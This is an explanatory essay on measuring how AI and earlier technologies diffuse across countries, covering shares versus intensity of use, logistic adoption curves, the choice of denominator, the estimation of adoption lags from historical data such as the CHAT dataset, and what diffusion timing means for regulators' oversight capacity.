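# Measuring how AI spreads across countries, and why adoption lags matter for oversight

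## What it means for a technology to spread across countries

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms, sectors and countries over time. Artificial intelligence is diffusing unevenly. Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly the rich industrial countries) used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South (which includes most of Africa and Latin America and much of Asia). Generative AI products are software, such as chatbots, that produces text, images or code on request. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, also reports the highest national rates, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, and a rate of 18.8% worldwide.

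AI has spread nearly twice as far in the North as in the South, measured by Microsoft's count of people aged 15 to 64 who used an AI product. That count treats a student who occasionally tries a chatbot the same as a programmer who works with one all day. It doesn't measure hours of use or how long ago people started. Whether the gap is growing depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Microsoft (2026) put first-quarter use at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, and described the gap as widening. By the second quarter it had widened again in percentage points, from 12.1 to 12.6, but the ratio stayed at about 1.8 because use in each group grew by about 5%.

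### Two invented countries

Most of the confusion about who is "behind" in AI comes from treating several different quantities as one. An example helps separate them. Two imaginary countries, Alda and Bora, each have ten million people of working age. A foreign company invented an AI assistant in 2020, and it is now 2035.

A technology is available in a country if people there can obtain it, however many of them use it. The company opened its service to Alda in 2020 and to Bora in 2022, which made it legally and commercially available, but some people in a country can still lack the means to use such a service. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, connectivity or computing that AI use requires. People in a Boran village without power cannot use the assistant, even if the sign-up page accepts Boran phone numbers.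 Access does not guarantee adoption either. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak skills, management and institutions among the barriers to adoption, alongside poor electricity and connections.

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The first Aldans used the assistant in 2021 and the first Borans in 2023, so the adoption lags are one year and three years. The lag was informative for railways and power stations, because a country had to build something large before anyone could use them. It is less informative for a service that arrives over the internet, because the lag ends as soon as a handful of people try the service.

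The share of users is the fraction of people or firms that use the technology at all. Economists call it the extensive margin. In 2035 it is 60% in Alda and 30% in Bora.

A gap of 30 percentage points is hard to picture and hard to compare with a gap in, say, electricity, so economists often express it in years. The usage lag is the number of years since a leading country had the other country's current level of use. Alda was at Bora's current level, 30%, in 2031, so Bora's usage lag is four years. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) gives real examples, with the United States as the leader. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

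Catch-up time is the number of years a country needs, at its own present pace, to reach the leader's present level. Bora is adding three percentage points a year and has 30 to go, so its catch-up time is ten years. The usage lag was only four because Alda covered the same ground at 7.5 points a year. If both countries move in straight lines, the two quantities are tied together:

catch-up time = usage lag × (leader's past pace ÷ follower's present pace) = 4 × (7.5 ÷ 3) = 10 years

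A headline that puts Bora "four years behind" would therefore be true, but a reader would be wrong to infer that Bora will reach 60% in 2039. If it keeps gaining three points a year, it will get there in 2045, six years later. "Present pace" could also mean a constant growth rate. Three points on a base of 30 is growth of 10% a year, and at that rate Bora would double its share in a little over seven years. Either way, Alda's share will probably have risen by then.

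### Equal shares, unequal use

Suppose Bora had matched Alda, and 60% of working-age people in both countries used the assistant in 2035. Aldan users spend ten hours a week with it and Boran users spend two, which averages to six hours a week per working-age person in Alda and 1.2 in Bora. Alda passed 1.2 hours per person in 2031, when 30% of its working-age people used the assistant for four hours a week each. Bora's usage lag is therefore zero when measured by share of users and four years when measured by hours per person.

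The traditional method of measuring adoption leaves out intensity of use, which is how much people or firms use a technology once they have adopted it. Economists call this the intensive margin. Comin and Mestieri point out that the traditional method counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. They use bank cards as an example. Card transactions per person equal the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, so a country where few people hold cards but use them often can have as many transactions per person as one where most people hold cards.

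Clark (1987), cited by Comin and Mestieri, studied cotton mills around 1910, when spindles and looms had already spread. The study found that how intensively mills used these machines accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries.

South Korea is a rare case with data on both how many people use AI and how much they use it. The country's central bank surveyed workers in 2025 and again in 2026, the second time reaching 16,342 employed people aged 18 to 64, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026). The share who used generative AI rose from 51.8% to 66.5%, an increase of 28%, and their weekly use rose from 5.9 hours to 8, according to IANS's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026). If the hours are averages over users, total hours per worker grew by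 about 74%, and more than half of that growth came from users spending more time with AI. Workers' recollections of their hours are less reliable than their answers about whether they use AI at all, but the error would have to be very large to make the growth in hours per user negligible.

The terms used in company publications can be misleading here. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that "intensity of use" increased among the leading economies, but its evidence is that more than 30% of working-age people now use AI in 26 of them. That figure measures how many people use AI, not how much each person uses it.

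### The S-shaped curve

A plot of a technology's use in one country against time is a diffusion curve, and economists have had a standard shape for it since the 1950s. The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why American farmers in some areas had taken up hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that breeders make by crossing selected lines, so much earlier and more completely than farmers elsewhere. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same type of curve, the logistic, to the data for each state and each crop-reporting district. The formula is

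Y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where Y is the share of users at time t (for Griliches, the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed) and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The three remaining letters are the parameters, the numbers that differ from place to place. K is the ceiling, the level at which the share finally settles. The slope, b, sets the speed: the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes about 4.4 ÷ b years. And a slides the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, which it reaches when t = −a ÷ b, and the second half of the climb mirrors the first. Writing for a general scientific audience, Griliches (1960) summarised a diffusion pattern by its origin (the date of beginning), its slope and its ceiling, and said that the interesting question was what made these differ between areas.

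For example, if Alda's ceiling is 80%, its figures of 30% in 2031 and 60% in 2035 imply a slope of about 0.40. The curve passes a tenth of its ceiling late in 2026, is steepest in 2032 and passes nine-tenths in 2037.

The logistic curve is S-shaped because the number of new users each year is proportional to both the number of existing users and the room left below the ceiling. Growth is slow at first because there are few users, and slow at the end because there is little room left. One family of theories holds that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, much as they catch an infection. Another holds that people and firms differ in what adoption costs or earns them, and that each adopts once it is profitable. Both produce S-shaped curves, so a good fit does not show which is right. Looking back on his work, Griliches wrote that he "was not entirely happy" with a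 formula in which adoption advances simply because time passes. He had also tried a version in which profitability drove the rate of adoption. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) used later data and better estimating techniques to re-examine how far profitability explained the differences between states.

Early data reveal almost nothing about the curve's ceiling, which matters a good deal for AI. While Y is small, the formula is approximately K × e^(a + bt), so a low ceiling with an early start looks just like a high ceiling with a late one. If Alda's ceiling were 40% instead of 80%, with the same slope and an earlier start to compensate, adoption in 2025 would be 3.9% instead of 4.1%, a difference that no survey would detect. By 2035 it would be 34% instead of 60%. A country where one person in ten uses AI today could be in the early part of either curve.

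The logistic also suits shares of users much better than intensity. A share cannot pass 100%, so a fixed ceiling makes sense. Electricity per person has no such limit, since households that already have power go on buying appliances. In 2008, Comin and colleagues tested the logistic on 5,678 technology-country pairs, mostly with measures that include intensity. According to Comin and Mestieri, the team first excluded pairs where the data covered only the late, flat stage of diffusion and those where the technology had become obsolete. The logistic fitted badly in 53% of the remaining 3,921 pairs. The most common problem was a ceiling that kept rising. In other cases the fitted curve sloped downwards even though nothing had replaced the technology, as with cars per person in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars. Measures that include intensity therefore need a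 different curve, and the one Comin and Mestieri use separates late arrival from low use.

### Choosing the denominator

The choice of denominator can change a country's share of users as much as the number of users can. In the earlier example, 60% of working-age people in Alda and 30% in Bora use the assistant. If 95% of working-age Aldans but only 40% of working-age Borans are online, then 63% of Alda's working-age internet users and 75% of Bora's use the assistant, which puts Bora ahead. Dividing by people of all ages gives a different result. If working-age people make up 65% of Aldans and 50% of Borans, and nobody else uses the assistant, the shares are 39% and 15%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but Alda's share rises from 2 times Bora's to 2.6 times.

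The same choice affects the comparison between North and South. Microsoft names limited access to electricity, internet connections and digital skills as obstacles to AI use in the Global South, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (InfoQuest) on the company's second-quarter figures. If a smaller share of people are online there than in the North, measuring AI use as a share of internet users would bring the ratio between the two groups below 1.8. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft also found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for AI models to learn from.

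Adoption rates also change when the denominator is workers or firms. Microsoft's second-quarter figures for the working-age population are 40.6% for South Korea and, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), 33.0% for the United States, which puts South Korea about a fifth ahead. Among workers, IANS cites Bank of Korea figures of 66.5% for South Korea and 43% for the United States, a lead of more than half. The two leads differ partly because of the denominator and partly because separate researchers asked separate questions in the two countries. The published numbers are not enough to distinguish these effects.

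Counting firms can distort measures of adoption further, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Suppose a Boran town has one bank with 5,000 staff and 99 shops with five staff each. If everyone at the bank uses AI and nobody in the shops does, 1% of firms use it and so do 91% of workers. A tax office that wants to help small businesses should look at the share of firms, while a labour inspector who worries about AI in the workplace needs the share of workers.

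### Timing and oversight

The inspector is an example of oversight capacity: the legal powers, staff, skills, data access and money needed to find and correct harmful AI use. Upstream oversight applies to the companies that develop AI models, which are mostly in a few countries, and could include testing a model before its release. Downstream oversight applies where people use AI, and is the job of national and sector regulators such as a bank supervisor or a medicines agency. The company behind the assistant needs scrutiny before the first Aldan signs up, regardless of Bora's share of users. Bora's own regulators need to be ready by the time its banks and clinics rely heavily on the assistant, which depends more on intensity than on first use. A four-year usage lag gives them a chance to learn from Alda's mistakes, but the lessons may not fully carry over, because Borans in 2035 are using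 the 2035 assistant, while Alda reached the same level of use with the 2031 model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. It also found that most of the measures developers use to manage risk were still voluntary, so a country that has not yet built downstream oversight relies largely on promises made by companies abroad.

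## How adoption lags are estimated from historical records

Statistical yearbooks list how many telephone lines a country had in 1930, but seldom the year its first telephone arrived. Economists therefore work backwards from the later figures to estimate the adoption lag. They assume that use of a technology follows a curve of the same shape in every country, and calculate when each country's curve must have begun. The same calculation gives an estimate of how intensively the country uses the technology.

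### The CHAT dataset

The main studies apply this method to the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes series by series. The dataset covers 104 technologies, including 44 in health care and 19 in transport, across 161 countries. Its annual figures begin in the early nineteenth century for the oldest technologies and end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn compiled it from volumes of historical statistics, the databases of bodies such as the World Bank, and trade publications such as the *International Cotton Bulletin*.

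The series in CHAT measure different kinds of things. For electricity, CHAT records the kilowatt-hours a country generates, including what the power stations themselves consume. It also counts telephone lines connected to the public network, computers designed for one person's use, and tons of steel made by each process. A few series are shares, such as the percentage of young children who have had a measles vaccine.

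Most of these measures, such as card transactions per person, mix the share of users with intensity of use, though the internet series counts only people with access. Comin and Hobijn accepted this because measuring the share of users requires data on individual firms or households, which hardly exist for most countries and periods. It also requires deciding who counts as a potential user, and that group can grow as the technology improves. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) shows that a country's electricity output depends on the share of its workforce that works with electricity, how much those workers produce with it, and the size of the economy. But only total output and the size of the economy are on record, so nobody can separate the share of users from intensity of use afterwards.

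CHAT also has many gaps. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) chose 25 major technologies with broad coverage of rich and poor countries. They still had data for only 1,841 of the 3,475 possible country-technology pairs across 139 countries, and only nine countries had data for all 25 technologies. Definitions also make some series hard to interpret. The aviation series counts passengers on airlines registered in a country, wherever they fly, so it is a poor guide to how much the country's own residents travel by air. Danish ship counts leave out ferries and fishing vessels until 1831 and include them afterwards, so the compilers used the one year with both counts to adjust the earlier figures. Some series, such as sailing ships, continue into the years when a newer technology was replacing the old one, so the later figures no longer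 measure diffusion.

### Shifts to the right and shifts down

In their survey chapter, Comin and Mestieri plot the logarithm of electricity production against time for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya. The four lines look like the same curve, steep at first and flatter later, shifted sideways and downwards by different amounts.

Late arrival shifts a country's curve sideways. If electricity arrives in one country 20 years later than in another, that country reaches every level of production 20 years later. Weaker use lowers the curve. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so if a country always produces half as much as another, its curve is 0.69 lower, which is the natural logarithm of 2.

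In any single year, late arrival and weak use of a technology look the same, because both mean low production. The slope of a country's adoption curve distinguishes them. The curve is still steep if the country started late, but already flat if it started early and uses little.

Comin and Mestieri turn this picture into an equation. With slightly simplified notation, it is

m = β₀ + β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − D − τ) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

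| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| m | Logarithm of a country's use of the technology, such as kilowatt-hours | Data |
| t | Calendar year | Data |
| τ | Year of invention | Historical sources |
| D | Adoption lag, in years | Estimate for each country and technology |
| β₁ | Height of the country's curve, which contains its intensity of use | Estimate for each country and technology |
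| β₀ | Trends that affect all technologies in a group of countries | Estimate for each group and decade |
| y | Logarithm of the country's total income | Data |
| l | Logarithm of its labour force, for which population stands in | Data |
| β₂ | Steady yearly growth as the technology improves | Estimate from leading countries |
| β₃ | The technology coefficient: how strongly demand responds to price | Estimate from leading countries |
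| μ | How much a country gains from having many versions of the technology | 1.3, from studies of price markups |
| α | One minus labour's share of income | 0.3, from US data |
| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | Remainder |

Income appears twice because it has two effects. Richer countries buy more of everything, and the y on its own reflects the assumption that a country with twice the income will want twice as much of the technology. But richer countries also pay higher wages, which makes the technology's products more expensive. Subtracting (1 − α)(y − l) accounts for this. The common trends, β₀, cover changes that affect the use of all technologies, such as general gains in productivity. Comin and Mestieri use only two groups of countries here, 17 Western ones (including Japan) and everyone else.

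### Why the bend reveals the lag

The adoption lag is part of the term ln(t − D − τ), where t − D − τ is the number of years since adoption. The model uses a logarithm because technologies keep improving. New versions appear continuously, so a country that adopted five years ago has five years' worth of versions in use. One more year adds 20% to that stock, compared with 5% for a country that adopted 20 years ago. Multiplying these rates by μ − 1, which is 0.3, shows that use grows by 6% a year in the first country and 1.5% in the second.

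The adoption date can be estimated from the growth in a technology's use. For simplicity, this example sets β₃ to 1, so the log term grows each year by 0.3 divided by the number of years since adoption. In 1920, after allowing for income and the other trends, use of a machine invented in 1880 is growing by 1.5% a year in Alda and 6% in Bora.

Alda: 0.3 ÷ 0.015 = 20 years since adoption, so it adopted in 1900 and its lag is 20 years

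Bora: 0.3 ÷ 0.06 = 5 years since adoption, so it adopted in 1915 and its lag is 35 years

The bend separates the effect of the machine's arrival date from any unrelated reason its use might grow faster in Bora every year. If the dates are right, by 1930 growth will have dropped from 6% to 2% in Bora, and only from 1.5% to 1% in Alda. A steady extra 3 percentage points a year in Bora would raise both of its growth rates but leave the four-point drop unchanged. In this formula, growth can drop four points over ten years only if adoption took place five years before the decade began.

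How much a country uses the technology doesn't affect its estimated adoption date, since β₁ moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. In Comin and Hobijn's example of steam and motor ships, Japan had more merchant tonnage than Argentina but a steeper curve, so they estimate that Japan adopted in 1901, later than Argentina in 1868. Their estimate is 1813 for the United States and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates are inferred from the curves rather than from records of ships arriving. Each is the year in which a curve that bends like the American one would have to start to match the country's later tonnage.

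Errors in β₃ change the estimated lags. We set β₃ to 1 to make the arithmetic easy, but Comin and Mestieri's average estimates imply a much higher value, about 4.6 for technologies measured by output and about 3.6 for those measured by counting machines. With 4.6, growth of 6% a year would mean that Bora had adopted 23 years before 1920, giving a lag of 17 years instead of 35. Alda's 1.5% would put adoption in about 1829, half a century before the invention.

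### The two stages, and how intensity is recovered

Most countries' series are too short or unreliable to determine β₂ and β₃, so Comin and Mestieri first estimate them from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest records. Germany replaces the United Kingdom for railways and the United States for tractors, because those countries' early data are missing. Comin and Mestieri then hold the two values fixed and jointly estimate the lags, heights and group trends that best fit the data for all the countries, around 2,500 numbers in total.

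Comin and Hobijn's earlier version took β₂ and β₃ from the United States alone and then treated every other country separately, so that bad data from one country could not distort the results for the rest. Relying on the United States worked poorly for telegraphs and passenger railways, which had both declined there by the end of the data. The American values often fitted other countries worse than a horizontal line would have.

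Intensity comes from the height of the curve, β₁. Comin and Mestieri compare each country's height with the Western average:

ln(intensity) = (β₁ − Western β₁) ÷ β₃ + (γ ÷ 2)(D − Western D)

Here γ is the yearly gain in productivity from newer versions of the technology, set at 0.7%. The last part of the formula corrects for late adoption. A country with a long lag uses older, less productive versions, which lowers its curve even if it uses them as intensively as other countries do.

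Suppose Bora's curve is 3 lower than the Western average and its lag is 40 years longer. Dividing −3 by 4.57 (the unrounded β₃) gives −0.66, and the correction adds 0.0035 × 40 = 0.14. The total is −0.52, so Bora's intensity is about 60% of the Western level. But a curve 3 lower means Bora produces only 5% as much with the technology as a Western country with the same income and the same number of years since adoption. "Intensity" in these studies is a parameter in a production model, so a reader who takes 60% to mean 60% as many kilowatt-hours will badly underestimate the gap.

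### How far to trust the estimates

The method can recover lags accurately if its model is correct. Comin and Hobijn generated 40 years of artificial computer data with known lags, and their estimates missed those lags by an average of two weeks. But because they generated the data from their own model, the test doesn't show whether real countries follow the model's curve.

For real countries, the equation explains on average 65% of the variation that remains after Comin and Mestieri remove the trends. They also let the bend differ from country to country, and in 94% of cases could not reject the hypothesis that it matched the bend in the leading countries. This is limited support, because a test on short, noisy series will often fail to reject a false hypothesis. Their re-estimates under other assumptions are more informative. The table gives the correlation between the original and new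 estimates, for all technologies together and for the median technology.

| Change to the method | Lags, all together | Lags, within a technology | Intensity, all together | Intensity, within a technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend may differ between countries | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Five country groups instead of two | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| No group trends | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
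| Income effect estimated, not set to one | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| μ estimated, not set to 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Years of decline left out | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The correlations for all lags together overstate how well the method works. Average lags range from 6 years for the internet to 130 for cotton spindles, so even a procedure that ranked countries badly would produce a high correlation if it put the technologies in the right order. The correlations within each technology are a harder test, and they are still fairly high. The weakest result is for intensity when the data determine μ, with a correlation of 0.57 overall but 0.89 within a technology. This suggests that the method ranks countries' use of tractors more reliably than it compares tractors with telephones.

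These checks all keep the assumption that each country's lag is constant. In the model, the lag D is both the delay before a technology arrives and, from then on, the age of the newest version in use. A country that got its first tractors 30 years late also gets every improved tractor 30 years late. If a country catches up over time, Comin and Hobijn expect the estimate to be weighted towards the lag at the time of adoption, when the curve bends most.

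#### Missing early years

The bend fades quickly. In the worked example, growth drops from 6% to 2% between the fifth and fifteenth years after adoption, but only from 0.6% to 0.5% between the fiftieth and sixtieth, a change that an ordinary recession would hide. A series that begins 50 years after adoption therefore contains almost no information about when adoption took place.

This is one of three reasons Comin and Hobijn give for their implausible estimates, which they define as ones that put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Another is noisy data, where the procedure tends to fit the flat part of the curve and place adoption far in the past. The third is growth that speeds up instead of slowing down, as happened in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. Of 1,278 country-technology pairs, 394 had implausible estimates, and they kept the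 836 whose estimates were both plausible and precise.

Later studies discarded a similar proportion or more. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of their pairs. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They kept 1,275 of 2,233 pairs (57%), including 63 of 64 for personal computers but only 49 of 139 for telephones and 20 of 117 for fertiliser. Their average lag for telephones therefore covers only about a third of the countries with telephone data, and those countries may not be typical.

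The rules for discarding estimates probably also make the average lag too long. An estimate that puts adoption far too early is discarded because the date is impossible, while one that is equally far off in the other direction can be kept. The precision test also tends to remove short lags. Comin and Mestieri, like Fink and colleagues, keep a lag only if it differs significantly from zero, meaning it must be at least about twice its standard error (the typical size of the statistical error). A 40-year lag with a standard error of 15 years passes, but a two-year lag with a standard error of 1.5 years fails, although it is ten times as precise. Comin and Hobijn's rule was better in this respect because it applied the same maximum standard error to short and long lags. That maximum depended on the technology's age and was about 11 years for electricity and 4.5 for the internet.

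#### The choice of invention date

In the equation, D and τ appear only as a sum, which is the year of adoption. Researchers can estimate that year from the data, but not how it divides between invention date and lag, so they have to choose the invention date themselves. Moving it ten years earlier adds ten years to every country's lag but doesn't change the gaps between countries.

Researchers measure adoption lags from different kinds of starting events. Comin and Hobijn date steamships from a patent (1788), electricity from the first commercial power station (1882), mobile phones from the first call on a portable handset (1973) and the internet from the introduction of TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computer networks exchange data (1983). Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and 4G mobile networks from their commercial launch in 2009. They find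 an average lag of 37 years for electric cars and two years for 4G. Some of that difference is real, but some arises because a prototype comes much earlier in a technology's life than a commercial launch. The 4G figures also measure availability rather than use, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a network.

### What the method would need for AI

To apply the method to AI, researchers would need a measure of use for each country that goes back to the first years of diffusion, preferably one that captures intensity, such as hours or requests instead of accounts. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each pair of country and technology, so a series that starts in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not be long enough until it included the figure for 2032. Monthly figures would help, since the curve bends most in its early years, but school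 holidays and new models can also change the shape of a monthly curve.

Even monthly figures may be too coarse to date a technology's arrival in a country. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and about 25% one month later. Much of the variation in when countries first used it therefore fell within a few weeks. Estimates of lags that short would mostly fail the significance test, while an estimate that people were using ChatGPT in 2012 would pass the plausibility test because of its ten-year allowance.

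β₂ and β₃ would also be difficult to estimate, because no country has a long AI series. Researchers could use the values for the internet or computers instead, but the estimated lags would depend heavily on that choice. In the worked example, a different β₃ cut Bora's lag from 35 years to 17. The controls for common trends wouldn't work either, because they take one value per decade and so would be constant from 2020 to 2029.

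The most serious problem is the assumption of a constant lag. People in a country that gains access to a chatbot in 2024 get the 2024 model on the first day, rather than starting with the 2022 model and staying two years behind. They have as many versions available as users in the leading country, so the equation's log term is the same in both places and the bend no longer shows which country started later.

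AI companies usually announce when they open a service in a country, so researchers can look up many arrival dates that they would have had to infer for the telegraph. Comin and Mestieri's separation of late arrival from weak use therefore applies to AI better than their method of inferring arrival dates. Once the arrival date is known, a country's remaining shortfall, after allowing for income, reflects how many people use AI and how much they use it. The usage lag expresses that shortfall in years more simply, because it needs no invention date.

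Calculating an adoption lag for AI requires an invention date, and there are at least three candidates. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model that outside developers could build into their own products. ChatGPT followed in 2022. If people first used generative AI in 2022 in one country and in 2024 in another, the two countries' lags are five and seven years with the 2017 date, two and four with 2020, and zero and two with 2022. The later country's lag is 1.4 times the earlier one's with the 2017 date and twice as long with the 2020 date. With the 2022 date the ratio is undefined, and so is the logarithm of the zero lag, which economists would need to add AI to their usual regressions of lags on invention dates.

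The choice of starting date matters most for claims that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. The internet's average lag is about six years, counted from 1983. A country that first used generative AI in 2023 has a lag of six years if AI dates from the transformer in 2017, but one year if it dates from ChatGPT in 2022. The transformer is the closer match, since the 1983 date also marks a technical foundation that the public had hardly heard of. A consistent comparison that started from ChatGPT would also count the internet's lag from the later date when ordinary people could use it. The choice makes no difference to a regulator who wants to know how many years another country is ahead of their own, because a two-year gap between countries is two years whichever starting date is used.

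## How electricity, computers and the internet spread

Electricity took an average of 47 years to reach a country after the first commercial power station opened in 1882. The personal computer took 14 years from its invention, and the internet took six. Comin and Mestieri estimated these figures as part of a study of 25 technologies. The average adoption lag across all 25 was 42 years, but a tenth of the lags were eight years or shorter and a tenth were 82 years or longer.

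Over two centuries, poorer countries have eliminated much of their delay in getting new technologies, but they still use them less intensively than richer countries do.

### Shorter lags

Newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. Comin and Mestieri find that for each year later a technology was invented, its adoption lag is 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. Over a century, this shortens the lag by about 53% in Western countries and 65% elsewhere.

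Fink and colleagues study 31 technologies, including solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). They find an average lag of 41 years, and they also find that lags have declined faster in developing countries. The table gives some of their results, with their logarithmic estimates of intensity converted into percentages of the average for advanced economies.

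| Technology | Invention date | Average lag (years) | Average intensity | Countries with usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% | 35 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% | 71 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% | 63 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% | 43 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 8 | 110% | 23 |
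| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% | 43 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% | 32 |

The gap between early and late countries is a better guide to convergence than the average lag, because it doesn't depend on the choice of invention date. For electricity, the earliest tenth of countries had lags of 19 years or less and the latest tenth had lags of 71 years or more, a gap of 52 years. The gap is six years for personal computers and eight for the internet.

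Some recent technologies have still spread slowly. Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but the average adoption lag is 56 years for solar power and 14 for transplants. A country can start transplanting kidneys with one good hospital, whereas solar power was too expensive for most uses until recently.

Fink and colleagues also found that technology on its own explains 58% of the variation in lags, country on its own explains 28%, and the two together explain 72%. These figures overlap because the data cover different technologies in different countries. Without the overlap, technology explains 44% and country 14%, and another 14% could belong to either. A forecaster therefore learns about three times as much from knowing the technology as from knowing the country. Fink and colleagues' text gives the shared part as 28%, but in their table 28% is the part that neither explains.

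They write in the abstract that lags fell to 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with their data. The only such technologies they include are 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years. The average for all technologies invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may cover a longer period than the abstract states.

### The gap in use

Comin and Mestieri put the intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level. The figure from Fink and colleagues for developing economies is 53%. Both are too high as descriptions of poorer countries, because each is an average over the whole sample, including the rich countries, which average 100% by construction. Comin and Mestieri's average log intensity of −0.76 covers 1,189 estimates, and 306 of those are for Western countries, with an average of zero. The average for the other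 883 must be lower:

−0.76 × 1,189 ÷ 883 = −1.02, and e^−1.02 = 36%

The same correction lowers 53% to about 43%. The table's percentages also include rich countries, so developing countries' intensity must be below the 50% shown for computers and the 44% shown for the internet. The gap in actual kilowatt-hours or computers is even wider.

Comin and Mestieri conclude that this gap has grown. Outside the West, relative intensity falls by 0.50% for each year later that a technology was invented. Their fitted line drops from 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983. The rate of decline ranges from 0.37% to 0.89% depending on the model's assumptions.

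The averages for individual technologies look more like a gap that opened in the late nineteenth century and never closed than a steady decline. In Comin and Mestieri's sample, average intensity is between 63% and 83% for the seven technologies that date from before 1860, such as railways and the telegraph. It drops to 34% for the telephone and 27% for cars, then recovers to 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. Comin and Mestieri tested for a single drop around 1860 and found that a steady decline fits better overall, but the averages for later technologies give little reason to expect each new invention to spread more unequally than the last.

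### The effect on incomes

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To see how much of this divergence technology could explain, Comin and Mestieri simulated two economies that differed only in their adoption lags and intensity of use, which were set to the estimates for Western countries and for the rest of the world. In the simulation, the best available technology begins to improve faster in 1765, and the income gap grows by a factor of 2.95 from 1820 to 2000. They put the actual growth at a factor of 3.9, so the simulation accounts for about 75% of it.

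Late arrival and low intensity mattered at different times. In the full simulation, the income gap grows by 32% by 1900. If intensity stays at its pre-industrial level, it grows by 16%, so lags account for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. But when that second simulation continues to 2000, relative incomes end up almost where they were in 1820. Shrinking lags narrowed the income gap in the twentieth century, while diverging intensity widened it by more.

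These results depend on the model, including its assumption that 25 well-documented technologies are typical of the others. Comin and Mestieri also don't try to explain why some countries use technologies less. Possible reasons include taxes, political opposition and a shortage of complements, such as roads for cars. If something else held back both income and technology, providing more technology might raise income less than the 75% figure implies.

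### Has the gap in use begun to close?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the intensity gap widened through much of the twentieth century and is now narrowing, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. If the gap is narrowing, the history of the telephone and the car would be a poor guide to AI.

It comes from 2G, 3G and 4G, the technologies in Fink and colleagues' sample that date from after 1990. For all three, the data measure how many people a network covers rather than how many use it. A gap in coverage tends to close by itself, because once rich countries have covered nearly everyone, only the other countries have room to grow.

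This matters a great deal for mobile phones, where average intensity is 43% for the phones themselves but between 98% and 135% for the networks. Personal computers and the internet are also digital, but they date from before 1990, so they aren't in the group that supposedly shows convergence. Their average intensities, 50% and 44%, are close to electricity's 46%, even though they came a century after the first power station.

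The statistical evidence is also thin, with only three technologies, whose average levels of intensity (110%, 98% and 135%) fall and then rise. The series starts above 100%, so there was no shortfall to make up. Fink and colleagues put the improvement at 1.22% for each later year of invention in one regression and 0.45% in another. The 1.22% is the slope of a line through the three network generations alone. The regression that gives 0.45% has no separate starting level for them, so its line must rise from the older technologies' level in 1820 to that of modern networks. The 0.45% therefore mostly reflects high coverage, which is little evidence of convergence.

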